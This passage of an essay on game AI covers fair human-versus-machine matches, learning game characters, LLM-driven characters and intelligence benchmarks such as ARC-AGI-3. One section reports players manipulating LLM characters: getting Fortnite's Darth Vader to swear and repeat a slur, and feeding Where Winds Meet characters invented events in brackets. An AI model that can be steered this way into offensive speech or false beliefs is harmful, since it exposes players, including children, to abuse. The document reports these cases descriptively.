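Kasparov had complained that he couldn't study Deep Blue's earlier games, though IBM had prepared openings to use against him. In *Dota 2*, the main complaint was that OpenAI Five had direct access to the game's data. A person has to click on units one at a time to check details that the program received all at once. A Motherboard article quoted by Canaan and colleagues compared the program to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, close to the human figure of about 250, but observers still saw it interrupt spells in ways that looked impossible for a person. Berner and colleagues didn't think the differences had much effect on the comparison with human players.

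Irpan (2019) reduced the criticisms of AlphaStar to its view of the whole map and its rate of actions. DeepMind had pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with MaNa's 390. Korzekwa found that in one game MaNa was fastest early on, when he switched rapidly between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar was fastest in battle. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute during combat, whereas AlphaStar exceeded 500 for more than five seconds on six occasions, with perfect accuracy. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he found this harder to prove than he had expected.

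The Escapist also objected that DeepMind used a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so a player who spotted a weakness could not exploit it in a rematch.

DeepMind consulted professional players and imposed limits on the final version. It had to view the game through a camera and could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. It also had a delay of about 110 milliseconds between seeing something and acting, and often looked at the game only about every third of a second. TLO said it now felt "very fair". The limited version didn't dominate professionals as the earlier one had, which supports the critics. But it also had to learn three races and several maps, so the limits can't explain the whole difference.

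Canaan and colleagues argue that no match could be completely fair unless the machine were practically a human being. OpenAI Five, for example, had 45,000 years of practice, while someone who plays eight hours a day for twenty years gets less than seven. How fair a match needs to be depends on what it is supposed to show. Superhuman speed is an advantage if the aim is to control many machines at once, so there is no reason to remove it. But to show better strategy, as DeepMind claimed to have done in January 2019, researchers first have to limit the machine's speed.

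### A champion compared with a scripted opponent

| | Scripted opponent | Champion program |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Give the player a particular experience | Win |
| Cost of training | None, though people must write and adjust the rules | Weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of processors |
| Cost of running | A small part of one processor | For AlphaStar, a high-end graphics card |
| Predictability | A programmer can find the rule behind an action | The network gives probabilities, and the reasons are spread over millions of weights |
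| Ease of change | Edit a rule or a number | Train again, sometimes after altering the network |

Running a trained program takes less hardware than training it. AlphaStar needed 384 chips to train but only one consumer graphics card to play. In a commercial game, though, that card is already rendering the graphics.

Changes to the game are a bigger problem. Blizzard, the maker of *StarCraft II*, replaced some of the maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's online test. Instead of retraining the program, Vinyals and colleagues had it play only on the four of the seven maps it had been trained on. A studio couldn't sell an opponent that didn't play on the new maps.

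OpenAI had to keep up with new versions of *Dota 2*, including one that it adopted eight days before the match with OG. The team developed what it called surgery, a way to enlarge or alter the network without losing its skill, and used it more than twenty times. Starting again after each change would have taken an estimated 40 months instead of ten. But OpenAI Five ended up weaker than a program trained from scratch on only the final version of the game, which needed two months and about a fifth of the computing, and beat OpenAI Five in more than 98 per cent of games.

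Studios need opponents their customers can beat. Weaker versions from earlier in the same training run may not suit, because they don't play like human beginners. Early in training, OpenAI Five's heroes wandered aimlessly. The version of AlphaStar from its first training stage is more promising because it copied people, but it was still too strong for most players.

Chess programmers have gone further with imitation. Buffett (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, wanted a practice partner that plays like a random person of any chosen rating, and found that a champion engine such as Stockfish plays nothing like one. His program, Chessbook-1, predicts what a human would play, including the mistakes people make when short of time, so a brilliant move that no human of that rating would find counts as an error. He tested it on 30,000 positions from human games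 played after its training data ended.

A strong program can still have qualities that customers would like. OpenAI had trained its program only with copies of itself as teammates, but it also worked with humans. The commentator Sheever, who played alongside it, liked that her computer-controlled teammate sacrificed itself for her because "he believed in me". Getting such a program from a demonstration into a finished game takes a lot more work, though the racing program Gran Turismo Sophy later made it into one.

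### How well language models play

Researchers have since turned to general-purpose language models, which were not built for any one game. Kaggle, a Google company, runs a public contest called Game Arena in which these models play each other. In its first chess contest, in August 2025, the models read the position as text and had no access to chess software. Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition tournament, while the ratings came from more than 40 games between each pair of models.

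Game Arena later added poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which players talk, accuse each other and vote. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that models could notice when a player's votes didn't match their public claims. In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all the rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Newer models have come out since, so these rankings don't show which model is best in late 2026. They also compare models only with each other, so a top-ranked model isn't necessarily strong by human standards.

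*ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 chess games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. The models were probably older than today's best, because conference papers take months to appear. Extra chess training improved a small model's play a good deal, which suggests that lack of practice was part of the problem.

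A language model can play much better with a specialist network built into it. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, which combines a small language model with a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives Queen a rating of 2,697, which is grandmaster strength, and the engine's network on its own a rating of 2,987. By the Elo formula, Queen would score about 16 per cent against that network. Without the network, the language model lost all 32 of its games and was rated 514. That rating probably understates what a small model could learn, since this one was trained to rely on the engine. Still, Queen's strength clearly comes from the engine's network, while the language model explains the moves in words.

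There is less evidence about fast video games. In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a 2026 match between his company's model Grok 5 and the best human team at *League of Legends*, a game similar to *Dota 2*. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reports that, under his conditions, the model would see the game only through a camera and would react and click no faster than an average person. These conditions would address the main complaints about the 2019 matches, but no match seems to have been reported since.

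## Learning characters: the games that gave up some control

Studios have mostly kept hand-written characters because designers want to control them and testers want to check them. If scripts serve players best, players should dislike characters that learn, or at least not notice the learning. Several commercial games since 1996 allow a rough test of this. In all of them, the developers let the program learn or improvise some decisions and fixed the rest by hand, so the results depend on which decisions they left to the program.

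### *Creatures*

In *Creatures* (1996), a game from the British company Millennium Interactive, the player raises small furry animals, teaching them words, stroking or slapping them with a hand-shaped pointer, and breeding them. According to the technical paper *Creatures* (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996), each animal has a brain of about 1,000 artificial neurons, a simulated body chemistry, and about 320 genes that specify both.

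When a toy is in a creature's line of sight, the neuron for toys switches on, so the creature doesn't have to recognise the toy from an image. Objects in *The Sims* came already labelled in much the same way. The brain attends to one object at a time and chooses one of 16 actions, such as "activate it" or "walk west". A script then carries out the action, and another script, attached to the object, determines what happens, so the creature learns only which action suits which situation.

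Even so, there are too many situations to list. The brain receives about 128 signals from the senses and the body, and a situation can be any combination of one to four of them, which makes about 11 million. Only 640 neurons are available to record these combinations. They start with random connections, become connected to combinations that occur, and are freed if a combination stops being useful. Because combinations can overlap, a creature can apply past experience to new situations. Grand and colleagues imagine a creature that has had bad experiences kissing things with staring eyes and hitting big green things. When it first meets a big green thing with staring eyes, it is likely to try something other than kissing or hitting it.

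Rewards come from a creature's body chemistry. Each drive, such as hunger or tiredness, is a chemical whose level rises with the need. Anything that raises a drive also produces a punishment chemical, and anything that lowers one produces a reward chemical, as long as the drive is above zero. The paper's example is a shower, which makes a creature less tired but sleepier. If a shower removes up to 30 units of tiredness and adds 10 of sleepiness (invented numbers), a creature with 50 units of tiredness gets 30 units of reward and 10 of punishment, so it learns to shower when it is tired. A creature with only 5 units gets 5 of reward and 10 of punishment, so it learns not to shower when it is barely tired. Creatures learn to eat when hungry and not when full in the same way, though no developer wrote that rule.

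One bad experience shouldn't put a creature off something for life. Each connection therefore has a short-term weight, which changes sharply, and a long-term weight, which changes slowly, and the two drift towards each other. Suppose a connection that discourages eating a certain plant has both weights at 0.1, and one poisoning raises the short-term weight to 0.5. If the short-term weight drifts four times as fast as the long-term one, they meet at 0.18. The creature avoids the plant strongly at first, then only weakly unless the plant poisons it again.

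A newborn creature inherits a mixture of its parents' genes, and copying errors occasionally drop, duplicate or alter one. The genes describe parts, such as a chemical reaction or a region of the brain, rather than traits such as courage. The developers gave up control over what each animal would be like, but they could protect vital genes from copying errors, and they designed the rest so that no mutation could crash the program.

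All this used about half of the processor's time. With ten creatures, the program had to process some 20,000 neurons a second, so each brain ran only about twice a second. That is fast enough for a pet but would be too slow for a guard in a gunfight.

Toby Simpson, one of the developers, told three stories about the game at a 1997 discussion that Woodcock moderated. In the first, a programmer came back from lunch to find more than 30 creatures where he had left one. He then saw a creature carry an egg to the incubator and leave it there until it hatched. Simpson said the creature had discovered by accident that this produced more creatures, and that creatures like company. In the second, two creatures were best friends, and when one died of old age, the other stayed beside the body until it starved. In the third, a player sent in a creature whose brain had evolved two regions, or lobes, beyond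 the usual nine. The developers tested it and found it learned slightly faster than normal.

These anecdotes come from a company that was trying to sell the game. The egg story fits the way creatures learn, because if being near others lowers a drive, hatching an egg brings a reward. To confirm this explanation, someone would have to check that the creature took eggs to the incubator more often than it dropped them elsewhere. The second story is weaker evidence of grief. A creature attends to one object at a time, so what looked like grief may have been a fault that left its attention stuck on the body. The extra lobes are the easiest to verify, since they are recorded in the genes, but one slightly quicker creature doesn't show that breeding generally improved the animals.

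Grand and colleagues saw creatures that appeared to cooperate in playing with a ball, and chases that looked like "unrequited love", but they found it very difficult to tell how much of this was genuine and how much observers were reading into it. This is the ELIZA effect again, though unlike a soldier who calls for imaginary reinforcements, the creatures did learn, and players could check this by teaching them something.

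The paper offers no experimental results, on the grounds that "Sales figures will be our results". The game did well by that standard. Times Higher Education reported in October 1998 that it had sold 600,000 copies. Simpson said in TES's *gene genies* that the developers "didn't know how it was going to go" when they released the game.

Other developers admired *Creatures* but didn't copy it. Most people at the 1997 session thought well-designed rules were probably enough for a fun game, and that characters like these would be harder to constrain. The makers of *Creatures* replied to this sort of objection in an article for Game Developer, arguing that conventional AI can handle only the problems it was programmed for. That is a disadvantage in a large world full of surprises, but most studios were making games whose problems they had chosen themselves.

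### *Black & White*

In *Black & White* (2001), from Peter Molyneux's studio Lionhead, the player is a god with a giant animal as a helper. The creature learns from the player, who can stroke or slap it after it does something, or give it an order, which it takes as a sign that the task is a good one. It can also copy what it sees villagers, other creatures or the player doing, and it learns from its own experience. It is born knowing that eating cures hunger but not which things are food, so it may bite a fence, find it horrible, and avoid fences afterwards.

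*Artificial Intelligence in Games* (Wexler, 2002), a student paper that draws on notes by the game's lead AI programmer, Richard Evans, explains how this worked. The program used a different method for each kind of knowledge. For single objects, it stored labels with numbers, such as how much a fence (1.0), a shallow river (0.5) or a rock (0.1) obstructs walking. For desires, it used perceptrons, very simple neural networks that multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. For opinions about types of object, it built decision trees, which are sets of questions that branch according to the answer.

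Wexler reproduces Evans's example of a creature that has attacked nine towns:

| Town attacked | Defence | Tribe | Player's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Weak | Celtic | +0.4 |
| Enemy | Medium | Greek | +0.2 |
| Enemy | Medium | Aztec | 0.0 |
| Enemy | Strong | Norse | −0.2 |
| Enemy | Strong | Greek | −0.4 |
| Friendly | Weak | Celtic | −1.0 |
| Friendly | Weak | Aztec | −1.0 |
| Friendly | Medium | Greek | −1.0 |
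| Friendly | Strong | Norse | −1.0 |

The program looks for the question that sorts the attacks into groups with the most similar feedback. *Black & White* measured this with entropy, a measure of disorder, but a simpler measure shows the idea, the sum of the squared differences between each feedback score and its group's average. Sorting the towns into friends and enemies gives the lowest total, 0.40, compared with 2.48 for defence and 2.52 for tribe. The first question is therefore whether the town is friendly, and if it is, the creature doesn't attack. Among enemy towns, it attacks weak ones and leaves strong ones alone. For those with medium defences, the choice depends on the tribe, and the creature attacks Greeks but not Aztecs.

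Learning the first part of this from nine attacks is impressive. The last part is doubtful because it depends on one attack on each tribe. The player may have nothing against attacking Aztecs and may just have been busy at the time. A creature with fewer examples can draw much worse conclusions. If it attacks only the weak, friendly Celtic town and gets slapped, it can't tell from the slap whether the player objects to attacking friends, Celts or the weak.

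Lionhead limited the damage such mistakes could do, so a badly brought-up creature could make a mess but couldn't ruin the story. It could change its mind about what to eat or whom to attack, but a fixed table determined which action would satisfy each desire, and the creature couldn't plan a sequence of actions. The villagers followed tables too, and the rival god appeared only in scripted missions. Molyneux said an intelligent rival would take up time the player could spend on the creature, though Wexler suspects that bugs and delays also played a part.

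Before release, Molyneux said in GameSpot's *Black & White Updated Q&A* that there was "absolutely no limit" to what a creature could learn. Four years after the game came out, he said in GameSpot's *Black & White 2 Updated Q&A* that the learning system was one of the game's flawed parts, along with its opening and the need to manage villagers in detail. In the sequel, he said, players could see the creature's thoughts, teach it a specific lesson, and change their minds about what they had taught it. These changes suggest that the learning itself was less of a problem than players not knowing what the creature had learned. Bungie had reached a similar conclusion about the scripted aliens in *Halo*, but a misunderstanding does more harm in a game about teaching, because the player then teaches the wrong thing.

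Players weren't put off by a character that learns. MCV's *Playing God is fun, but reigning in ambition is the real divine* estimates that the *Black & White* series sold 2.5 to 3 million copies on PC. An anonymous commenter on Slashdot's *Talking 'Bout Game AIs* pointed out that perceptrons and decision trees were nothing new, but still called the game's AI the best in a consumer game. This doesn't show that the learning caused the sales, since the game also had lavish graphics and a famous designer. But *Black & White* and *Creatures* do show that players will buy a game whose characters surprise their designers.

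### Gran Turismo Sophy

Other studios confined learning to a narrower task. Yannakakis mentions the Drivatars of *Forza Motorsport* (2005), computer drivers that learned by imitating people, and the strategy game *Supreme Commander 2* (2010), which used four evolved neural networks, one each for land units, ships, bombers and fighters. These networks decided only how a platoon should react when it met an enemy. Yannakakis argues that success in commercial games depends mainly on how well the AI fits the game's design. Racing suits learning well because the aim is clear and a car has few controls.

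Sony's researchers set out to build a program that could beat the best human drivers. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) describes how they trained the program, Gran Turismo Sophy, to play *Gran Turismo Sport*, a realistic racing game. Ten times a second, Sophy chose how far to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. It received exact data about its own car, the road ahead and the cars nearby, instead of a picture of the track.

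Sophy learned by trial and error on PlayStation 4 consoles, which ran the game at normal speed. One neural network chose the actions, and others estimated how much reward would follow. They estimated the range of possible outcomes as well as the average, which is useful in racing because a bold overtaking move may gain a place or end in a crash. Sophy could get round a track after a few hours of training. Within a day or two it was faster than 95 per cent of the human players in the researchers' comparison group, and it then trained for more than a week to take the last tenths of a second off its lap times.

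Sophy earned most of its reward for progress along the track. It lost reward for leaving the track, hitting walls and letting its tyres slide. It gained some for catching and passing other cars, and lost some when they did the same to it. Its training opponents included the game's built-in drivers and other versions of Sophy, so the training was partly self-play. The researchers also staged situations that a fast car racing alone would seldom meet, such as crowded starts.

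Sportsmanship was the hardest thing to express as a number. Racing drivers must not cause avoidable collisions, but human stewards judge each case and may disagree about who was at fault. The researchers therefore used several penalties, including one for any contact, regardless of fault, and one for hitting another car from behind.

The size of the penalty for a collision affects how aggressively the program drives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an overtaking move is worth 20 points and has a 30 per cent chance of causing a collision. With a penalty of 40, the move is worth 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 8 points on average, so a program trained to maximise points will barge through. With a penalty of 100, the move is worth −10, and the program waits for a safer chance. With a penalty of 1,000, it would avoid even a move with a 3 per cent risk and spend the race stuck behind slower cars. A designer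 can't write "be firm but fair" in the reward, and so has to find numbers that produce that behaviour. This is the loss of direct control that designers complain about, though here the people in charge had a fairly good idea of what they wanted.

In July 2021, Sophy recorded faster laps than top human drivers on all three tracks when each drove alone. But when four Sophy cars raced four humans, the human team won 86 points to 70. Driving fast was evidently easier to learn than driving in traffic. The researchers enlarged the network, adjusted the rewards and improved the mix of training opponents. Sophy's team won the October rematch 104 to 52.

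Sophy could beat champions, but it wasn't yet suitable for ordinary players. Wurman and colleagues had trained it separately for each combination of car and track, whereas customers expect to choose from hundreds of cars. Ordinary players also needed a chance of winning. Sony first released Sophy to the public in early 2023, as a temporary mode in *Gran Turismo 7*. Players could choose beginner, intermediate or expert races, and the opposing cars differed in performance, so a beginner could chase a skilful opponent that was driving a slower car. Players could also race Sophy one-on-one in equal cars. Emoji above the Sophy cars showed their supposed feelings, which served the same purpose as barks.

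Giving Sophy a slower car avoids the problem Mick West described, in which a weakened program makes mistakes no human would make, because Sophy can still drive properly and lose. Sony brought the program back later in 2023 as a permanent part of the game, with about 340 cars on nine tracks. This suggests that players liked it well enough, although a company also has other reasons to show off its own research. Sophy is the clearest case of a champion program that became a commercial opponent, but it had learned only the driving. People had built the tracks and decided which cars would race and how strong the opposition should be.

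### Characters driven by language models

A language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so a character that uses one can answer remarks that no writer foresaw. It can say almost anything, so designers have much more to restrict than they did with earlier learning characters, which had to choose from a short list of actions.

Epic Games tried this on a large audience in May 2025, when it added a talking Darth Vader to *Fortnite*. Players who defeated him could recruit him as a companion and speak to him through a microphone. Google's Gemini model generated his replies, and ElevenLabs software voiced them as the actor James Earl Jones, with his family's agreement. The model improvised the conversation, while the rest of the game stayed as it was. Within hours, players had got Vader to swear and repeat a slur, and Epic quickly released a fix. The American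 actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, filed a complaint alleging that the company had replaced performers' work without bargaining over it.

Players noticed this character and many enjoyed him, but they could also make him say dreadful things. That is a serious fault in a product for children, and testers could hardly have ruled it out, because a few employees can't try everything that millions of players will think of.

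*Where Winds Meet*, a Chinese martial-arts game released worldwide in November 2025, uses a chatbot for some minor characters, whom players can befriend by talking to them. Players soon found that they could win a character over by typing in brackets that something had happened. If a character was worried about a missing relative, for example, the player could write that the relative had just walked in. The model could not reliably tell a player's description from an event in the game, although the game's own data would have shown that the relative wasn't there. Players shared these tricks as jokes, and the tricks did little harm because the main story didn't depend on the friendships.

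In *F.E.A.R.*, the program chose the soldiers' actions before their lines, so what they said usually matched what they did. A language model writes a character's words first, or without regard to the action, so the character may agree to something it can't do. To prevent this, a developer can have the model choose from a list of actions the game supports and let conventional code carry them out. Ubisoft tested a version of this idea in *Teammates*, an experimental shooting game that it showed in November 2025 after trying it on a few hundred players. The player gives orders to two squad members in ordinary speech, such as where to take cover. In such a game, the model has to interpret the order, but it doesn't have to work out how to take cover.

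The life-simulation game *inZOI*, which Krafton released unfinished in March 2025, uses a language model for decisions rather than conversation. The player can describe a character's personality in a sentence or two, and a small model uses the description to produce the character's thoughts and influence what they do next. This resembles the way *The Sims* scores activities, except that the player can write "generous but hates mornings" instead of setting numbers. Characters still choose from activities the developers made.

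The games also differ in who pays for the computing. The model in *inZOI* runs on the player's own graphics card, which costs the studio nothing per use but takes capacity from the graphics and excludes people with unsuitable cards. A model on a company's servers works for everybody, but every reply costs the company money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spoken reply costs a fifth of a cent and a keen player hears 100 replies in an evening, for a total of 20 cents. If the studio earned $20 from the sale, it would have spent all of it on that player's replies after 100 evenings. A script costs a lot to write but almost nothing to run, so a studio that sells a game once has good reason to prefer scripts. A subscription game could cover the running cost more easily.

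Prices could also change after release. In a 2026 interview with 80 Level, *Game AI Expert Explains Where AI Actually Belongs in Game Development*, Luke Dicken, a former head of AI at the game company Take-Two, argues that AI companies are subsidising their services and will have to charge more. He cites a coding tool whose users commonly saw their costs rise ten- or twentyfold after it switched to usage-based pricing. With a tenfold rise, the player in the example would use up the $20 in ten evenings. Dicken accepts, for the sake of argument, that each unit of text is getting cheaper, but says that newer systems use far more text for each task. This matters more for programs that work through long problems than for a shopkeeper who gives short answers.

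Dicken also complains that the answers are unstable. The same question can get different replies, small changes in wording can have large effects, and the provider may alter the model after the studio has tested it. A studio can avoid the last problem by running its own copy of a model, but it still can't easily test every conversation.

### When is a learning character worth having?

Dicken's more basic objection to language-model characters would apply even if they cost nothing and were perfectly reliable. He quotes the designer Sid Meier's definition of a game as "a series of interesting choices" and says that free conversation adds choices without making them interesting. His example is a hotel receptionist the player must get past. In an ordinary game, a writer prepares a few lines that might work, each with its own consequences. With a language model, the player can say anything, and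 Dicken expects this to become tedious quickly and then frustrating, because most lines lead nowhere.

He doesn't defend scripts. *Creatures* got him interested in AI as a teenager, and he wants games to respond to each player as a good dungeon master, the person who runs a tabletop role-playing game, does. He thinks combat decisions are only a tiny part of that job, which also includes pacing, improvising and understanding what the players want. His example is *Left 4 Dead* (2008), a zombie game in which a program called the AI Director varied the monsters, the supplies and even the weather to make the tension rise and fall as in a horror film. The Director ran on an elaborate state machine and adapted to players very successfully without learning anything, so a game that adapts doesn't necessarily need a character that learns.

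Dicken's objection is convincing for a receptionist who is only an obstacle, but weaker where talking is the main activity. In *Suck Up!*, a comedy game from 2023, the player is a vampire who has to persuade suspicious townspeople, played by a language model, to let him in. What the player says decides whether he gets inside, so a larger range of possible lies makes the game better. Much of the fun is in inventing an excuse that nobody prepared for, which a writer's list of a few dozen excuses would not allow.

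A similar argument supports learning in *Creatures* and *Black & White*. Scripts work well for soldiers who live for a few seconds, because the player has no time to test them, but a player who teaches an animal not to eat villagers will watch it for hours to see whether it has understood. A rule that reliably makes the animal repeat whatever earned it a stroke and avoid whatever earned it a slap is already a simple learning method, so the studio can't fake the learning without disappointing the player.

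The case against learning characters is strongest for games in which learning is an extra. Players of *Don't Starve* were happier when they merely believed that the game was adapting to them. The maker of an ordinary shooting game could therefore advertise clever enemies, give them good barks and more health, and get much of the benefit for much less money. Training the enemies would mean paying for the training, checking behaviour that nobody wrote, and then holding the enemies back so that players could win.

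Studios that have succeeded with learning have usually kept it from affecting anything that could ruin the game. A *Creatures* animal couldn't crash the program, Lionhead's creature couldn't rewrite the missions, and Sophy controls only the car. Conversation is harder to confine, because an offensive sentence does harm as soon as a player hears it.

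## General intelligence: what games and game developers have contributed

Studios that tried characters that learn wanted to make better games. Some researchers thought games could also lead to human-level AI, a program with the full range of human mental abilities. They expected that studios would need such a program and that games would be a good place to build it.

### Games as the "killer application"

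Laird and van Lent (2000) made the best-known case for this in *Human-level AI's Killer Application*. A killer application is a use so attractive that people adopt a technology for it, as many offices bought their first computers to run spreadsheets. Laird and van Lent complained that AI had split into narrow specialities and that almost nobody was pursuing human-level AI, because no application needed it. They had tried military simulation first, since a few pilots in training need twenty or more other aircraft around them. By 1997 their group and its partners had built simulated aircraft that flew missions by themselves. But the work was expensive and required a lot of knowledge of military doctrine, so they turned to games.

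Their argument rests on four premises: games would soon need characters that behaved like people, existing methods such as state machines would not scale up to such characters, competition would lead studios to fund better AI, and games were cheap, rich environments for research.

Laird and van Lent expected humanlike characters to be most interesting in supporting roles, such as shopkeepers, who at the time gave canned replies to keywords. A convincing shopkeeper would have to combine language, common sense, teamwork and movement in one program. They also believed people played online because computer characters were so poor. But studios kept selling games with scripted characters for another 25 years, and people kept playing online. The talking characters of *Fortnite* and *Where Winds Meet*, which appeared only in 2025, are close to what Laird and van Lent described. Their studios used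 general language models that other companies had developed for other purposes, so games drew on AI research here instead of driving it.

The premise about state machines was partly right. Ubisoft and Monolith both found that large state machines became unmanageable. But they switched to planners, and other studios switched to behaviour trees. These methods organise hand-written behaviour better without making a guard any more like a person. The trouble with state machines showed that studios needed a better method, not that they needed human-level AI.

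Competition contributed the least of the forces the argument relied on. Laird kept expecting studios to compete on AI instead of graphics, but they didn't. His paper with van Lent contains two reasons why. Laird and van Lent thought a company could spend no more than one person-year on a game's AI, which would never pay for decades of basic research. They also noted that new techniques spread quickly through the industry, so a studio that paid for the research would soon share the benefit with its rivals.

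They were closer to the truth about hardware. They thought it "not at all unthinkable" that consoles would have dedicated AI processors within five years. Graphics cards with circuits designed for neural networks reached ordinary players in 2018, and games have mostly used them to sharpen images. By then, earlier graphics cards had already helped AI research. A graphics card performs the same simple calculation on many pixels at once, and neural networks need much the same kind of arithmetic, so players who paid for better graphics also helped pay for better AI. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks in 2012, was trained on two cards made for gamers.

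The premise about research has held up best. A game cost $49.95, people who knew it well were easy to find, and researchers could study thinking without building cameras and motors. Laird and van Lent's *Quake II* bot, which Laird and Duchi later tested in several versions, used a tenth of a 400-megahertz processor. It could anticipate an opponent by modeling the situation from the opponent's point of view and working out what it would do in that position, and could then set an ambush.

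Many researchers have used games since, but few of the best-known projects followed this plan. Laird and van Lent wanted to build characters that belonged to a game's world, and they set aside chess and Go because those games use only a few human abilities, such as search. The best-known later projects, including AlphaGo, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, built systems to take the human player's place and win.

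### Why skill at a game is not general intelligence

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published an influential objection to such projects in 2019. He told The Verge (2019) that people who make chess the measure of intelligence end up with "a system that plays chess, and that's it". He thought using *Dota* or *StarCraft* as the measure repeated the mistake.

François Chollet argues that skill at a game is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise it without making a program more adaptable. ARC Prize, the organisation he later co-founded, explains that unlimited prior knowledge or training data can raise a program's skill while hiding how little it can do with something new. Deep Blue's developers relied on knowledge, and had experts help write its estimates of chess positions. OpenAI relied on practice in *Dota 2*, and its program still couldn't master a few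 extra heroes in time to play them against professionals.

Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that neither it nor its developer prepared for. Suppose three programs play a new card game equally well. One learned it in ten games, another needed ten million, and an expert wrote the whole strategy into the third. By this definition, the program that needed ten games is the most intelligent, and the one with the built-in strategy has shown no intelligence because it didn't learn anything.

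The formal version uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Much simplified, a system's score on a task is

skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over many tasks. The difficulty of generalising is the share of the solution that the system couldn't have got from its training. If the shortest program for playing a new game well is 1,000 bits long, and 900 of those bits could be copied from the best solution to an earlier game, the difficulty is 0.1. If only 100 could be copied, it is 0.9.

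This formula can't be applied exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for everything. A tester also has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as prior knowledge. Someone who picks up a new shooting game in ten minutes may have played a dozen others, and has known since infancy that objects don't vanish when they go behind a wall. Chollet proposes comparing people and machines only on tasks that require basic knowledge, like this fact about objects, which both can be assumed to have.

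*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, objects to the definition itself. One of its speakers doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to learning efficiently, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. This seems right, because a mathematician who learns slowly and eventually proves a great theorem is surely intelligent, and a definition based only on speed of learning would miss much of what makes them so.

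Others care more about what a system can do than about how it learned. ARC Prize says artificial general intelligence (AGI) is popularly defined as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, and calls this a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. The two sides may still agree about any particular machine. An employer has no reason to care how much training a program needed if it does the job, unless the job keeps changing.

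The reply most relevant to games is that training a program to be skilled at enough tasks may also teach it how to learn. A program that practises one game learns that game, but one trained on a huge variety of tasks may pick up habits that work on new ones, such as trying each control to see what it does. Researchers have designed several kinds of test that could help to show whether this happens.

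### General game playing and the Atari collection

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of a game only shortly before it has to play. Michael Genesereth's group at Stanford University started an annual competition in 2005. The organisers wrote the rules in a machine-readable logical language. For the game of four counters, the rules would state the starting number of counters, the legal moves, and the points each player gets at the end. The programs had a short time to analyse the rules and then a fixed time for each move.

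Developers in the General Game Playing competition couldn't build in a strategy because they didn't know which games their programs would play. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008 with a Monte Carlo method. It chose moves by simulating many games, so nobody had to tell it what a good position looked like. This largely answers the objection that game programs rely on knowledge their developers built in. But the program received complete and exact rules, so it never had to discover how its world worked.

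In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets a program play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, without being given written rules. DeepMind's DQN, described in *Nature* in 2015, received only the screen image and the score, and learned by trial and error. It played 49 games and reached at least 75 per cent of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set.

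DQN used the same learning method and settings for every game, but DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each one, so each trained program was a specialist. Each program practised for the equivalent of 38 days, while the human tester had about two hours.

Researchers at the company Vicarious showed in 2017 how narrow such a specialist can be. They trained a similar program on *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out bricks, and then moved the bat slightly higher on the screen. A person would hardly notice the change, but the program's performance collapsed. The Atari tests therefore show that one learning method can produce many kinds of skill, but they do not answer Chollet's objection about practice.

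### ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games

Each puzzle in Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), showed a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver had to work out the rule that turned the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) was a harder version. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions.

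*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report on the test, describes a screen with a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nothing on the screen shows what the keys do, which object the player controls, or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. The instructions to an AI model added little, and began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

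Each game has several levels, starting with one easy enough to show how the game works. Later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game different, and treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together. Beyond the opening levels, random play had to succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts.

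The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. If people need h actions for a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

(h / a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating people. An AI that takes twice as many actions gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent, though in official tests the program stops it at five times. Thinking, however long, doesn't count as an action. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game of five levels the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15.

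Suppose an AI finishes three of the five levels. It matches people on level 1 and takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 2.25 / 15 = 15 per cent.

An AI would have earned 40 per cent for finishing three of the five levels as efficiently as people, but only 25 per cent for finishing all five at half that efficiency. A low score can therefore mean either that the AI never understood the game or that it wasted many moves before understanding it.

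The foundation reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person would finish them all. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. Six or more people finished many of the games, but a game that each tester had only a 10 per cent chance of finishing would still be kept about 26 per cent of the time.

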